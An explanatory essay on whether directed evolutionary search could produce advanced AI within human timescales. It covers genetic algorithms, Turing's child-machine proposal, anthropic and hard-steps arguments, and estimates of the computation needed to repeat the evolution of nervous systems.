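# Can evolutionary search produce advanced AI within human timescales?

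## Evolutionary search, and what it means to direct it

Evolutionary search finds good solutions by repeatedly copying candidates with changes and keeping those that score or survive best. Life on Earth developed this way, and since the 1950s computer scientists have written programs that apply the same procedure to engineering designs, game strategies and software. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describes the field as an approach to engineering in which people evolve solutions instead of constructing them from first principles.

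Since biological evolution eventually produced human beings, a program of this type might in principle produce an artificial intelligence. The open question is whether it could produce advanced AI within a human timescale, on hardware that people could build. "Advanced AI" here means a system at about human level or above across most cognitive tasks. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring systems to match or exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Human timescale" means years to a few decades of elapsed time, regardless of how many computers are running.

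### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The best-known form of evolutionary search on computers is the genetic algorithm, which mutates and usually recombines encoded candidates. John Holland invented it at the University of Michigan in the 1960s to study adaptation formally. In the same decade, Rechenberg used a related method, which he called evolution strategies, to tune the numerical parameters of devices such as airfoils.

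Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are four candidates, each a string of eight bits (ones and zeros). The fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate and so decides which ones the program copies, simply counts the ones, so the best possible string is eight ones in a row. The program starts from random strings:

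| String | Bits | Score | Expected number of picks as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The program then picks four parents at random, weighted by score. A string's expected number of picks is its score divided by the average score of 3. In this run, the program pairs B with D and then B with C. By chance, it picks C, which has the lowest score, and leaves out A.

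Each pair has a 70% chance of recombination, or crossover, in which the program cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails. In the example, B and D cross over after the first bit, while B and C are copied unchanged. Each bit then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mutating, or flipping to the opposite value. Two of the 32 bits flip here, which is unusually many at that rate, both from one to zero.

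| New string | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10110000 | B and D crossed over, one mutation | 3 |
| 01101110 | B and D crossed over | 5 |
| 00100000 | Copy of C | 1 |
| 01101110 | Copy of B, one mutation | 5 |

The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the population has lost its best string. Programmers often prevent such losses by carrying the best candidate over unchanged. The new strings replace the old ones and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations, sometimes more.

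None of these strings, old or new, has a one in the last position. Crossover can only recombine the ones already there, so selection can't produce a string of eight ones until a mutation puts a one in that position. With four strings and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the average wait is about 250 generations. With 1,000 strings, which Mitchell treats as a normal population size, the mutation occurs about once per generation. Selection can act immediately on heritable differences already in a population, which biologists call standing variation, but it has to wait for mutation to supply any others.

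There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a computer could try them all. Trying every possibility is infeasible for larger problems. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed on Earth. If each of them had tested a different sequence, they would have covered less than one part in 10^90 of the possibilities.

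Evolutionary search cannot rely on trying every possible candidate. When it succeeds, it is because similar candidates tend to have similar scores, so a small change to a good candidate has a fair chance of producing a slightly better one. Nobody knows how far this holds for programs that produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom state that the difficulty of the search depends on it.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the changes

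People who say that humans could "direct" evolution may mean either of two things, which affect its speed quite differently.

In directed selection, an experimenter chooses which variants reproduce, as a breeder does. Evolution in nature is undirected because nobody chooses a goal, and whatever survives and reproduces stays. Biologists define an organism's fitness by its chance of living to reproduce, or by the number of its offspring. The traits that raise fitness shift as the surroundings and the other organisms change.

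In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, a person writes the fitness function. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move, so a string of 200 bits encodes a whole route, and the score depends on how close to the exit the robot ends up.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a reader called torekp argued that an artificial search can take reproduction for granted and make it depend directly on an intelligence test, whereas an animal has to stay alive, find food and raise young before its intelligence can matter. Another reader, leplen, asked whether anyone can design a series of fitness functions that would lead a random search to general intelligence. This is a serious worry because general intelligence is harder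 to measure than the number of ones in a string or the distance to an exit, and a search selects for whatever the score rewards, even if that differs from the intended goal.

The other meaning is informed variation, in which a person or program uses knowledge of the problem to propose new candidates instead of generating them at random. In the eight-bit example, anyone who knows that the score counts ones can write a one in every position. The goal is the same, but this knowledge shortens the search from perhaps hundreds of generations to a single step.

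Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste in natural selection that an engineer could avoid, but they don't separate those that better selection would fix from those that require better mutations. Natural selection spends much of its force on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Directed selection avoids this waste because the experimenter can leave parasites out of the score. Natural populations also keep producing mutations that have reliably proved lethal, and nothing in the process exploits similarities between the effects of different mutations. An experimenter who bred only for intelligence would still get the lethal mutations at the usual rate, and would need a way of proposing better changes to avoid them.

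The phrase "undirected genetic algorithm" is loose. Mitchell reports that researchers have no agreed, rigorous definition of "genetic algorithm", but that the method "most often requires" a fitness function, so nearly every genetic algorithm has a goal that somebody chose. People who call one undirected usually mean that it starts from scratch, changes candidates at random and returns only a final score from each trial.

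A search can use mechanisms not found in nature and still be uninformed. Eiben, Haasdijk and Kernbach (2012) point out in *Embodied Artificial Evolution* that programmers have invented forms of selection and variation with no natural counterpart, including crossover between more than two parents. Such a mechanism may well help, but crossover between three parents can still mix them at random.

### Turing's proposal

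Both kinds of direction appear as early as Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Turing began with the labour of programming such a machine by hand. He guessed that it would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the game well, at least against a blind man. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write that much, provided they discarded nothing.

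Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. Nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection.

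Turing hoped the procedure would be faster than natural evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. This is directed selection, in which the experimenter can see that a machine learns well without waiting to count its descendants. Turing thought it equally important that the experimenter is "not restricted to random mutations". Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it, which is informed variation.

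| Process | What decides which variants reproduce | Where the changes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution | Survival and reproduction | Random mutation and recombination |
| Animal breeding | The breeder's choice | Random mutation and recombination |
| Simple genetic algorithm | A fitness function that a person wrote | Random mutation and crossover |
| Turing's child machine | The experimenter's judgement | Chance, plus changes the experimenter expects to help |

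Turing still thought it probably wise to give a learning machine a random element, because he expected that a very large number of different behaviours would satisfy the teacher and that a random search would find one of them. His 1948 report, published only after his death and quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, had already described evolution as a search for combinations of genes.

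Turing's 1950 paper offers little evidence about speed, though. He didn't estimate how much time either kind of direction would save. He began the discussion by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he reported only one small experiment with a child machine, which he did not consider a real success.

### Counting the work

We need units to compare the speed of two searches. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The number of FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^20 is four orders of magnitude more than 10^16.

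Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of continuous work. Ten such machines running for a year, or one running for ten years, would perform one order of magnitude more.

Adding computers does not always make an evolutionary search faster. Separate computers can score all the candidates in one generation at the same time, but the next generation cannot begin until those scores are in. Even with unlimited hardware, 500 generations would take about three weeks if each trial takes an hour, and 500 years if each trial takes a year.

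Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating his child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If a search had to raise every candidate for twenty years before judging it, 500 generations would take 10,000 years. But Turing also remarked that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. If learning sped up by the same factor, a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week, and 500 generations about ten years. That assumption is generous, since Turing wanted the factor of a thousand as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. Still, it shows why the FLOP a search needs and the years it takes should be estimated separately, since a search that needs little computation can still take centuries, and one that is quick in principle can need more hardware than anyone could build.

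### The argument from blind evolution to fast AI

The optimistic case has four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly, with no goal and no foresight.
2. Computers can run evolution.
3. People can direct the search, and direction makes it faster.
4. Domestication shows how much faster, since breeders have changed animals markedly within decades.

From these it is supposed to follow that artificial evolution could produce advanced AI within a human timescale.

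Most of this has circulated for years. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the evolutionary argument, evolution is extremely slow, random and erratic but still produced human intelligence, so intelligent humans with a plan should get there much faster. Shulman and Bostrom state the computational step more carefully. Their version assumes that genetic algorithms will soon be able to match, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimization that natural selection achieved in our evolutionary past. They set out this premise in order to test it.

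No well-known author seems to have made the step from domestication. It reconstructs what someone might naturally conclude after reading the evolutionary argument alongside the Siberian experiment in which researchers bred foxes for tameness. Those researchers directed selection by choosing the parents, but they relied on whatever inherited differences the foxes happened to have and designed no mutations. An argument that takes the speed of the fox experiment and applies it to engineers who design changes to programs switches the meaning of "direct" from choosing parents to designing the changes themselves.

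## Does the evolution of humans show that evolving intelligence is feasible?

Everyone in this debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, noted that birds, bats and insects proved heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought animal minds should give engineers similar confidence about machine intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

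The second premise covers a lot of ground. Shulman and Bostrom break it up and find two different arguments, which share their opening:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

A further premise of the argument from problem difficulty is that anything non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Engineers will therefore probably manage it before too long, possibly without running an evolutionary search. The weak point is the step from evolution to engineers, because any reason for optimism about engineers has to come from outside evolutionary history. The argument is also unnecessary for anyone who already expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems.

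The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies instead on computers soon becoming fast enough to match what natural selection did.

Both arguments fail without premise 2. If Earth was a rare success, a programmer might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to get intelligence once, which could increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

### Why success on Earth may prove little

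Shulman and Bostrom test premise 2 with two extreme hypothetical cases. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it.

The inhabitants of that one planet would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman illustrates this by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would probably find ourselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't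 very hard. The presence of intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The two leading answers are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. SIA adds that they should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

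Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up and discovers that her room is among the first ten.

Under SSA, she starts out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, whereas only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Her room number is therefore 100 times as probable on heads, so she should assign heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

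Under SIA, she instead favours tails by 100 to 1 before seeing her number, because tails creates 100 times as many people whom she might be. Seeing her number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, as before, so she ends at even odds.

The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them find that evolution produced them, whichever hypothesis is true. Under SSA, this observation therefore favours neither hypothesis, and people should keep whatever confidence in Hard Intelligence they had before. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times more likely relative to Hard Intelligence, because there would be that many times more planets with observers like us if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely,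 a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Our existence therefore makes premise 2 almost certain under SIA, but doesn't support it under SSA.

However, SIA favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve, over the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually arrived early, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it arrived so late. SIA also has the awkward consequence that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. People who reject SIA for this reason have to rely on evidence from the biological record.

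### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and everything it required, evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice or in another branch of life. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

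A fair amount of evidence suggests that intelligent behavior evolved independently in several lineages. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The lineage of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

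These cases are strong evidence that evolving memory, learning and tool use from the first nervous systems was not nearly impossible. They are weaker evidence about what came before and after. The worm already had neurons, and nervous systems evolved only once. Its nervous system may also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. There is a precedent in eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had.

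No lineage other than ours has reached human-level intelligence. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that don't scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and still be useless for other tasks. But the absence of a second lineage is only weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans drove many species extinct and took over the niche of dominant tool user. A species that does this will usually be the only one at its level, even if its kind of intelligence evolves easily.

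Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the worm onwards, there may be a very difficult step between crows and humans, or the worm's nervous system may have evolved by luck. The last possibility would be a bigger problem for an evolutionary search that starts from scratch than for engineers in general, since engineers can study animal nervous systems and copy what they learn.

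### The timing of evolution

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from when humans evolved. By the figures that Shulman and Bostrom use, evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, and Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion. Carter saw no reason for these times to be so close, since the first depends on biology and the second on the Sun.

Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours. Since this could be almost any length of time, it is probably either much shorter or much longer than the period in which the planet is habitable. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most such planets become uninhabitable before observers evolve, and observers exist only on the few where evolution happened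 to go unusually fast.

He attributed the slowness to a few "hard steps", changes essential to our existence whose average waiting time is long compared with the whole habitable period. If each step has a small, constant chance of happening per year and must wait for the one before it, the chance of completing *n* steps by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Earth is about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period, so the share that finish as early as we did is 0.8^*n*. With seven hard steps, this share is 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred, it is about two in ten billion, which all but rules out a long chain of hard steps.

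The timing of evolutionary steps doesn't show how hard each one was. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In the successful runs, a lock that would take ten hours on average and one that would take a million years both take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours. The time left when the last lock opens also tends to be about as long as the gaps between the hard ones. With *n* hard steps in a total time *T*, the average time left is *T*/(*n*+1), so 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion would suggest four hard steps.

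Published estimates are close to this. Watson's best guess in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life* (2008) is four steps. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) gives the same best guess, with a 95% range from 1 to 16. Carter first estimated one or two, when he expected Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years, but had raised his estimate by *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

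The evidence for more than one step is weak. Our arrival date is about twice as probable with four or five steps as with one, but *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) found that the single-step model scored slightly better after a standard penalty for the extra adjustable parameter.

The early appearance of life on Earth is also weak evidence that life arises easily. Life began within a few hundred million years of the end of the heavy meteorite bombardment, but if later steps were slow, only planets where life started early would have had time to produce observers. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites a statistical analysis in which Spiegel and Turner found that this one data point was compatible with the origin of life being either almost certain or astronomically improbable.

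For AI, where the hard steps fall in evolutionary history matters more than how many there are. Engineers already have computers, so they would not have to repeat a hard step at the origin of multicellular life. Carter's two candidates were the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. An AI project would have to repeat the second step in each pair.

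Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The researcher Ege Erdil suggests in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, that there were none, because apes evolved into humans too quickly. This seems too strong, because it assumes that the wait for a hard step began with the apes. If many clever animals had been in a position to take the same step for hundreds of millions of years, the wait was long even though the final change was quick.

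The timing also can't show whether intelligence depended on a one-time chance event. Suppose several nervous system designs are possible, few of them can scale up to human level, and whichever arises first shuts out the rest. Planets that start with a poor design would never produce observers, while those that start with a good one would have an ordinary timetable. Evolution might never replace its first design, but engineers can more easily abandon one and try another.

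### The dispute over hard steps

Astrophysicists, economists and futurists did most of the work on the hard-steps model. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) approach it from the history of the Earth in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each appears to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

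Mills and colleagues offer other reasons why an ability might appear to have evolved only once. The first lineage to acquire it may occupy all the available room and keep later ones out. Or the ability may have evolved several times and left no trace. For example, the merger of two cells that gave plants their light-gathering organelles looked unique until biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, about 100 million years ago. Three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

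Low oxygen may also explain why humans arrived so late, a delay for which Carter had found it hard to think of a cause. People need at least 53–59% of today's atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so no species like ours could have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history. If oxygen caused the delay, intelligence may have evolved fairly quickly once conditions allowed. This supports premise 2, because a search on a computer doesn't depend on oxygen levels.

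Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They accept that the rise of oxygen may have been improbable, in which case the luck was geological rather than biological. That would matter much less for designing an AI than for finding life on other planets.

Hanson answered them in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that each of the five changes might have been delayed until the environment was right, but he thinks this leaves their spacing unexplained. The five are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and about a billion years of habitable time remain. Hard steps would produce this pattern, and without them he considers it a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why we see no other civilisations. By his estimate, civilisations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies, so some step between dead matter and such a civilisation must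 be extremely improbable.

The argument from spacing deserves some weight, but not much. It relies on five events chosen from a long record by people who already knew the dates, and the longest gaps are two to three times the shortest. The argument from the empty sky is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the improbable step occurred in the evolution of brains. That step could come before the first neuron evolved or after civilisation began.

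### How much luck adds to the computation

Ajeya Cotra estimates that animal nervous systems have done about 10^41 FLOP of computation over the course of evolution, a figure she calls the evolution anchor. It covers only Earth, so if intelligence evolved here by luck, the computation needed to evolve it is higher, and Erdil has tried to estimate how much higher.

He starts from Hanson's model of civilisations spreading through space, from which he infers that life gets this far on roughly one planet in 10^20 over about 10 billion years. Simulating that many planets would multiply the computation by 10^20. But under the hard-steps model a longer run on a single planet is a far better use of computation than many separate runs. With ten hard steps, running one planet for 100 times as long raises its chance by 100^10, which is 10^20, and brings success to roughly even odds. In general the extra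 factor is about 10^(20/*n*):

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Extra computation on one planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10^20 |
| 2 | 64% | 10^10 |
| 4 | 41% | 10^5 |
| 7 | 21% | about 10^3 |
| 10 | 11% | 10^2 |

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, credit Erdil with a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. They give Hanson's estimate as about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, and his formula yields between six and seven orders of magnitude for three steps, so the correction could be larger than six. The timing evidence can't exclude two hard steps or one, which would make the correction ten or twenty orders of magnitude respectively. Erdil was tentative and described himself as confused by this whole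 style of reasoning.

Ahuja and Schmidt also report his argument that no correction is needed because everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, too recently to include a hard step. That argument would help if the search started with a working equivalent of an ape's brain. But the evolution anchor assumes a search that starts with the simplest nervous systems, which would also have to evolve everything in between. Octopuses and crows suggest that much of this is not hard, but they aren't evidence about how hard it was to evolve the nervous system they inherited from their common ancestor.

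The smaller corrections also make the search take longer. A simulated planet that runs for 100 times as long needs 100 times as many generations, one after another. A programmer could avoid the wait only if a population 100 times larger got through each hard step 100 times as fast, and every machine built on each success as soon as one of them found it.

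## The computation needed to repeat natural evolution

The corrections for luck multiply a base figure, which is the computation evolution would take if Earth's history were typical. Shulman and Bostrom made one estimate of this figure and Cotra made another, both by counting the computation done by nervous systems. Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary search, and scoring them for intelligence means running each one's brain while it develops, learns and acts. Neither estimate includes evolution before the first neurons, because a computer already has a power supply and the search doesn't need to evolve a metabolism.

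### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. They assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is on the high side, and get 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons altogether.

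The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation needs, and here the uncertainty is enormous. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. Multiplying the three numbers gives the speed required, and multiplying again by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation:

| Type of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
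|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic model | about 10^6 | 10^40 | about 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic model of each neuron's separate parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34. A total of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, while the least demanding models they mention use at least one.

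Correcting the slip strengthens their conclusion that a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. By their figures, computers gained an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. Starting from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, that growth would reach 10^31 FLOP/s, which matches the low end as they printed it but is three orders of magnitude short of the corrected figure.

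### Counting worms

Cotra starts from a different animal. Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her derivation in full. The earliest nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22, and she takes 10^21 as typical. If each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^25. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10^24, but there were far fewer people for nearly all of that time. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

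10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's estimate, spread over a single year, is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, slightly below the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The two methods give similar results at the low end because 10^25 neurons at one FLOP/s each perform as much computation as Cotra's worms.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, which has about 10^11 neurons, works out to 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying that rate to all 10^25 neurons would raise her total by four orders of magnitude, from about 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP. This probably overstates the computation needed to simulate an insect neuron, because human neurons have unusually many connections. Still, 10^41 is near the low end of what these methods can produce, so it is a poor choice for an upper bound.

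### The cost of a world

A simulation of evolution has to compute both the brains and the environment they react to. Training AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, likewise required the computer to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Sempere objects that Cotra counted the computation for the brains but left out the computation for their environment.

He gives two reference points: the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running either for all 10^16 seconds would add less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt, who collected the criticisms of the anchor and the size of each, therefore leave it at 10^41 after this correction. But one Minecraft world would be a poor habitat for 10^21 worms, and they made little progress in about twenty hours of looking for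 a better reference point.

Readers of Sempere's post also estimated the computation needed to simulate the environment. If simulating the brains takes 10^25 FLOP/s, simulating the environment can take another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s without changing the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10^12 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, or roughly one high-end graphics card. That might be enough for animals the size of a dog. Simulating separate surroundings for each worm, at 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

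One reader replied that a search on this scale could use fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time, instead of an environment resembling Earth. The environment would then take no larger a share of the computation than it does in other kinds of training. Cotra largely agreed, because video games and the programs that play them take roughly the same amount of computation to run. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

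Their expectation is plausible, but it rests on intuition. Nobody knows the simplest world in which general intelligence would evolve, or therefore whether this correction is negligible or adds seven orders of magnitude. The most extreme figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection, 10^60 FLOP, is a blogger's estimate for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. It deserves little weight because there is no reason to think intelligence depends on the position of every molecule in the sea.

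Jennifer Lin, whose review they summarise, adds two requirements. The simulated brains need bodies, or at least senses and some way of acting, and the programmer has to define the set of possible brains to search. Lin gives no figure for either, though she thinks simulating the first could take a significant fraction of the computation. The second may not be a matter of computation, because if the set contains no design that can reach human level, or none that small improvements lead to, the search will fail however long it runs.

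### Energy as a check

Animals get their energy from food, which ultimately comes from sunlight, so the supply of energy limits how much computing they can have done. Erdil converted the solar energy that reaches Earth into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, and got 10^45 FLOP.

No animal computes as efficiently as the Landauer limit allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the limit with the rate at which the human brain turns energy into computation, which lowers the bound to 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Using the rate for the whole human body lowers it further, to 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They regard both figures as upper bounds because they expect the average animal to be less efficient than a human.

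These upper bounds are slightly below the estimate they are supposed to exceed, but the figures are too imprecise for a factor of two or five to matter. The check also isn't independent, since converting a brain's energy use into FLOP requires an estimate of how many FLOP a brain performs, which was already uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months and published it as a draft. The computation neurons performed also differs from the computation needed to imitate them. If a faithful model takes a million operations to reproduce one useful operation in a neuron, a limit on the energy animals used doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate them.

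The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which reviews Cotra's forecast, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.

### How much a search could skip

Every correction so far either raises the total or leaves it about the same. The large reductions come from directing the search. Natural selection often worked against intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Populations also get stuck with designs that no small change improves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer could adjust the search when it gets stuck, set a series of gradually harder tests, and judge a candidate using far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a natural lifetime.

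They conclude that such improvements could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but say they have no basis for estimating how many. For all they know, it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Cotra's forecast allowed for a saving of about five orders of magnitude by 2100, which would lower the anchor to 10^36 FLOP.

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude can't be right if the search would otherwise need 10^41 FLOP. It would leave 10^16 FLOP, which the K computer could perform in one second, and if evolving human-level intelligence took so little computation, somebody would probably have done it by accident. A saving that large is believable only if the search would otherwise need the most computationally demanding neuron models, which require more than 10^50 FLOP.

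Some of the evolution that looks wasteful may also have been useful. Shulman and Bostrom leave out evolution before the first neuron, but they note that Baum thinks some of it matters for AI. He thinks the organisation of the genome is a valuable way of encoding candidates, and evolution had found it by the time brains appeared. A programmer who skips that stage has to supply an encoding that works as well.

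### Present hardware and the best possible chips

According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, and the computation available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. After six years at that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost fifteen orders of magnitude less than Cotra's anchor.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the size of the largest in late 2026, would run at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s if all of its power went to such chips and none of them was ever idle. That is five orders of magnitude faster than the K computer, though at lower numerical precision. The data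 centre would perform about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so it would take about two trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

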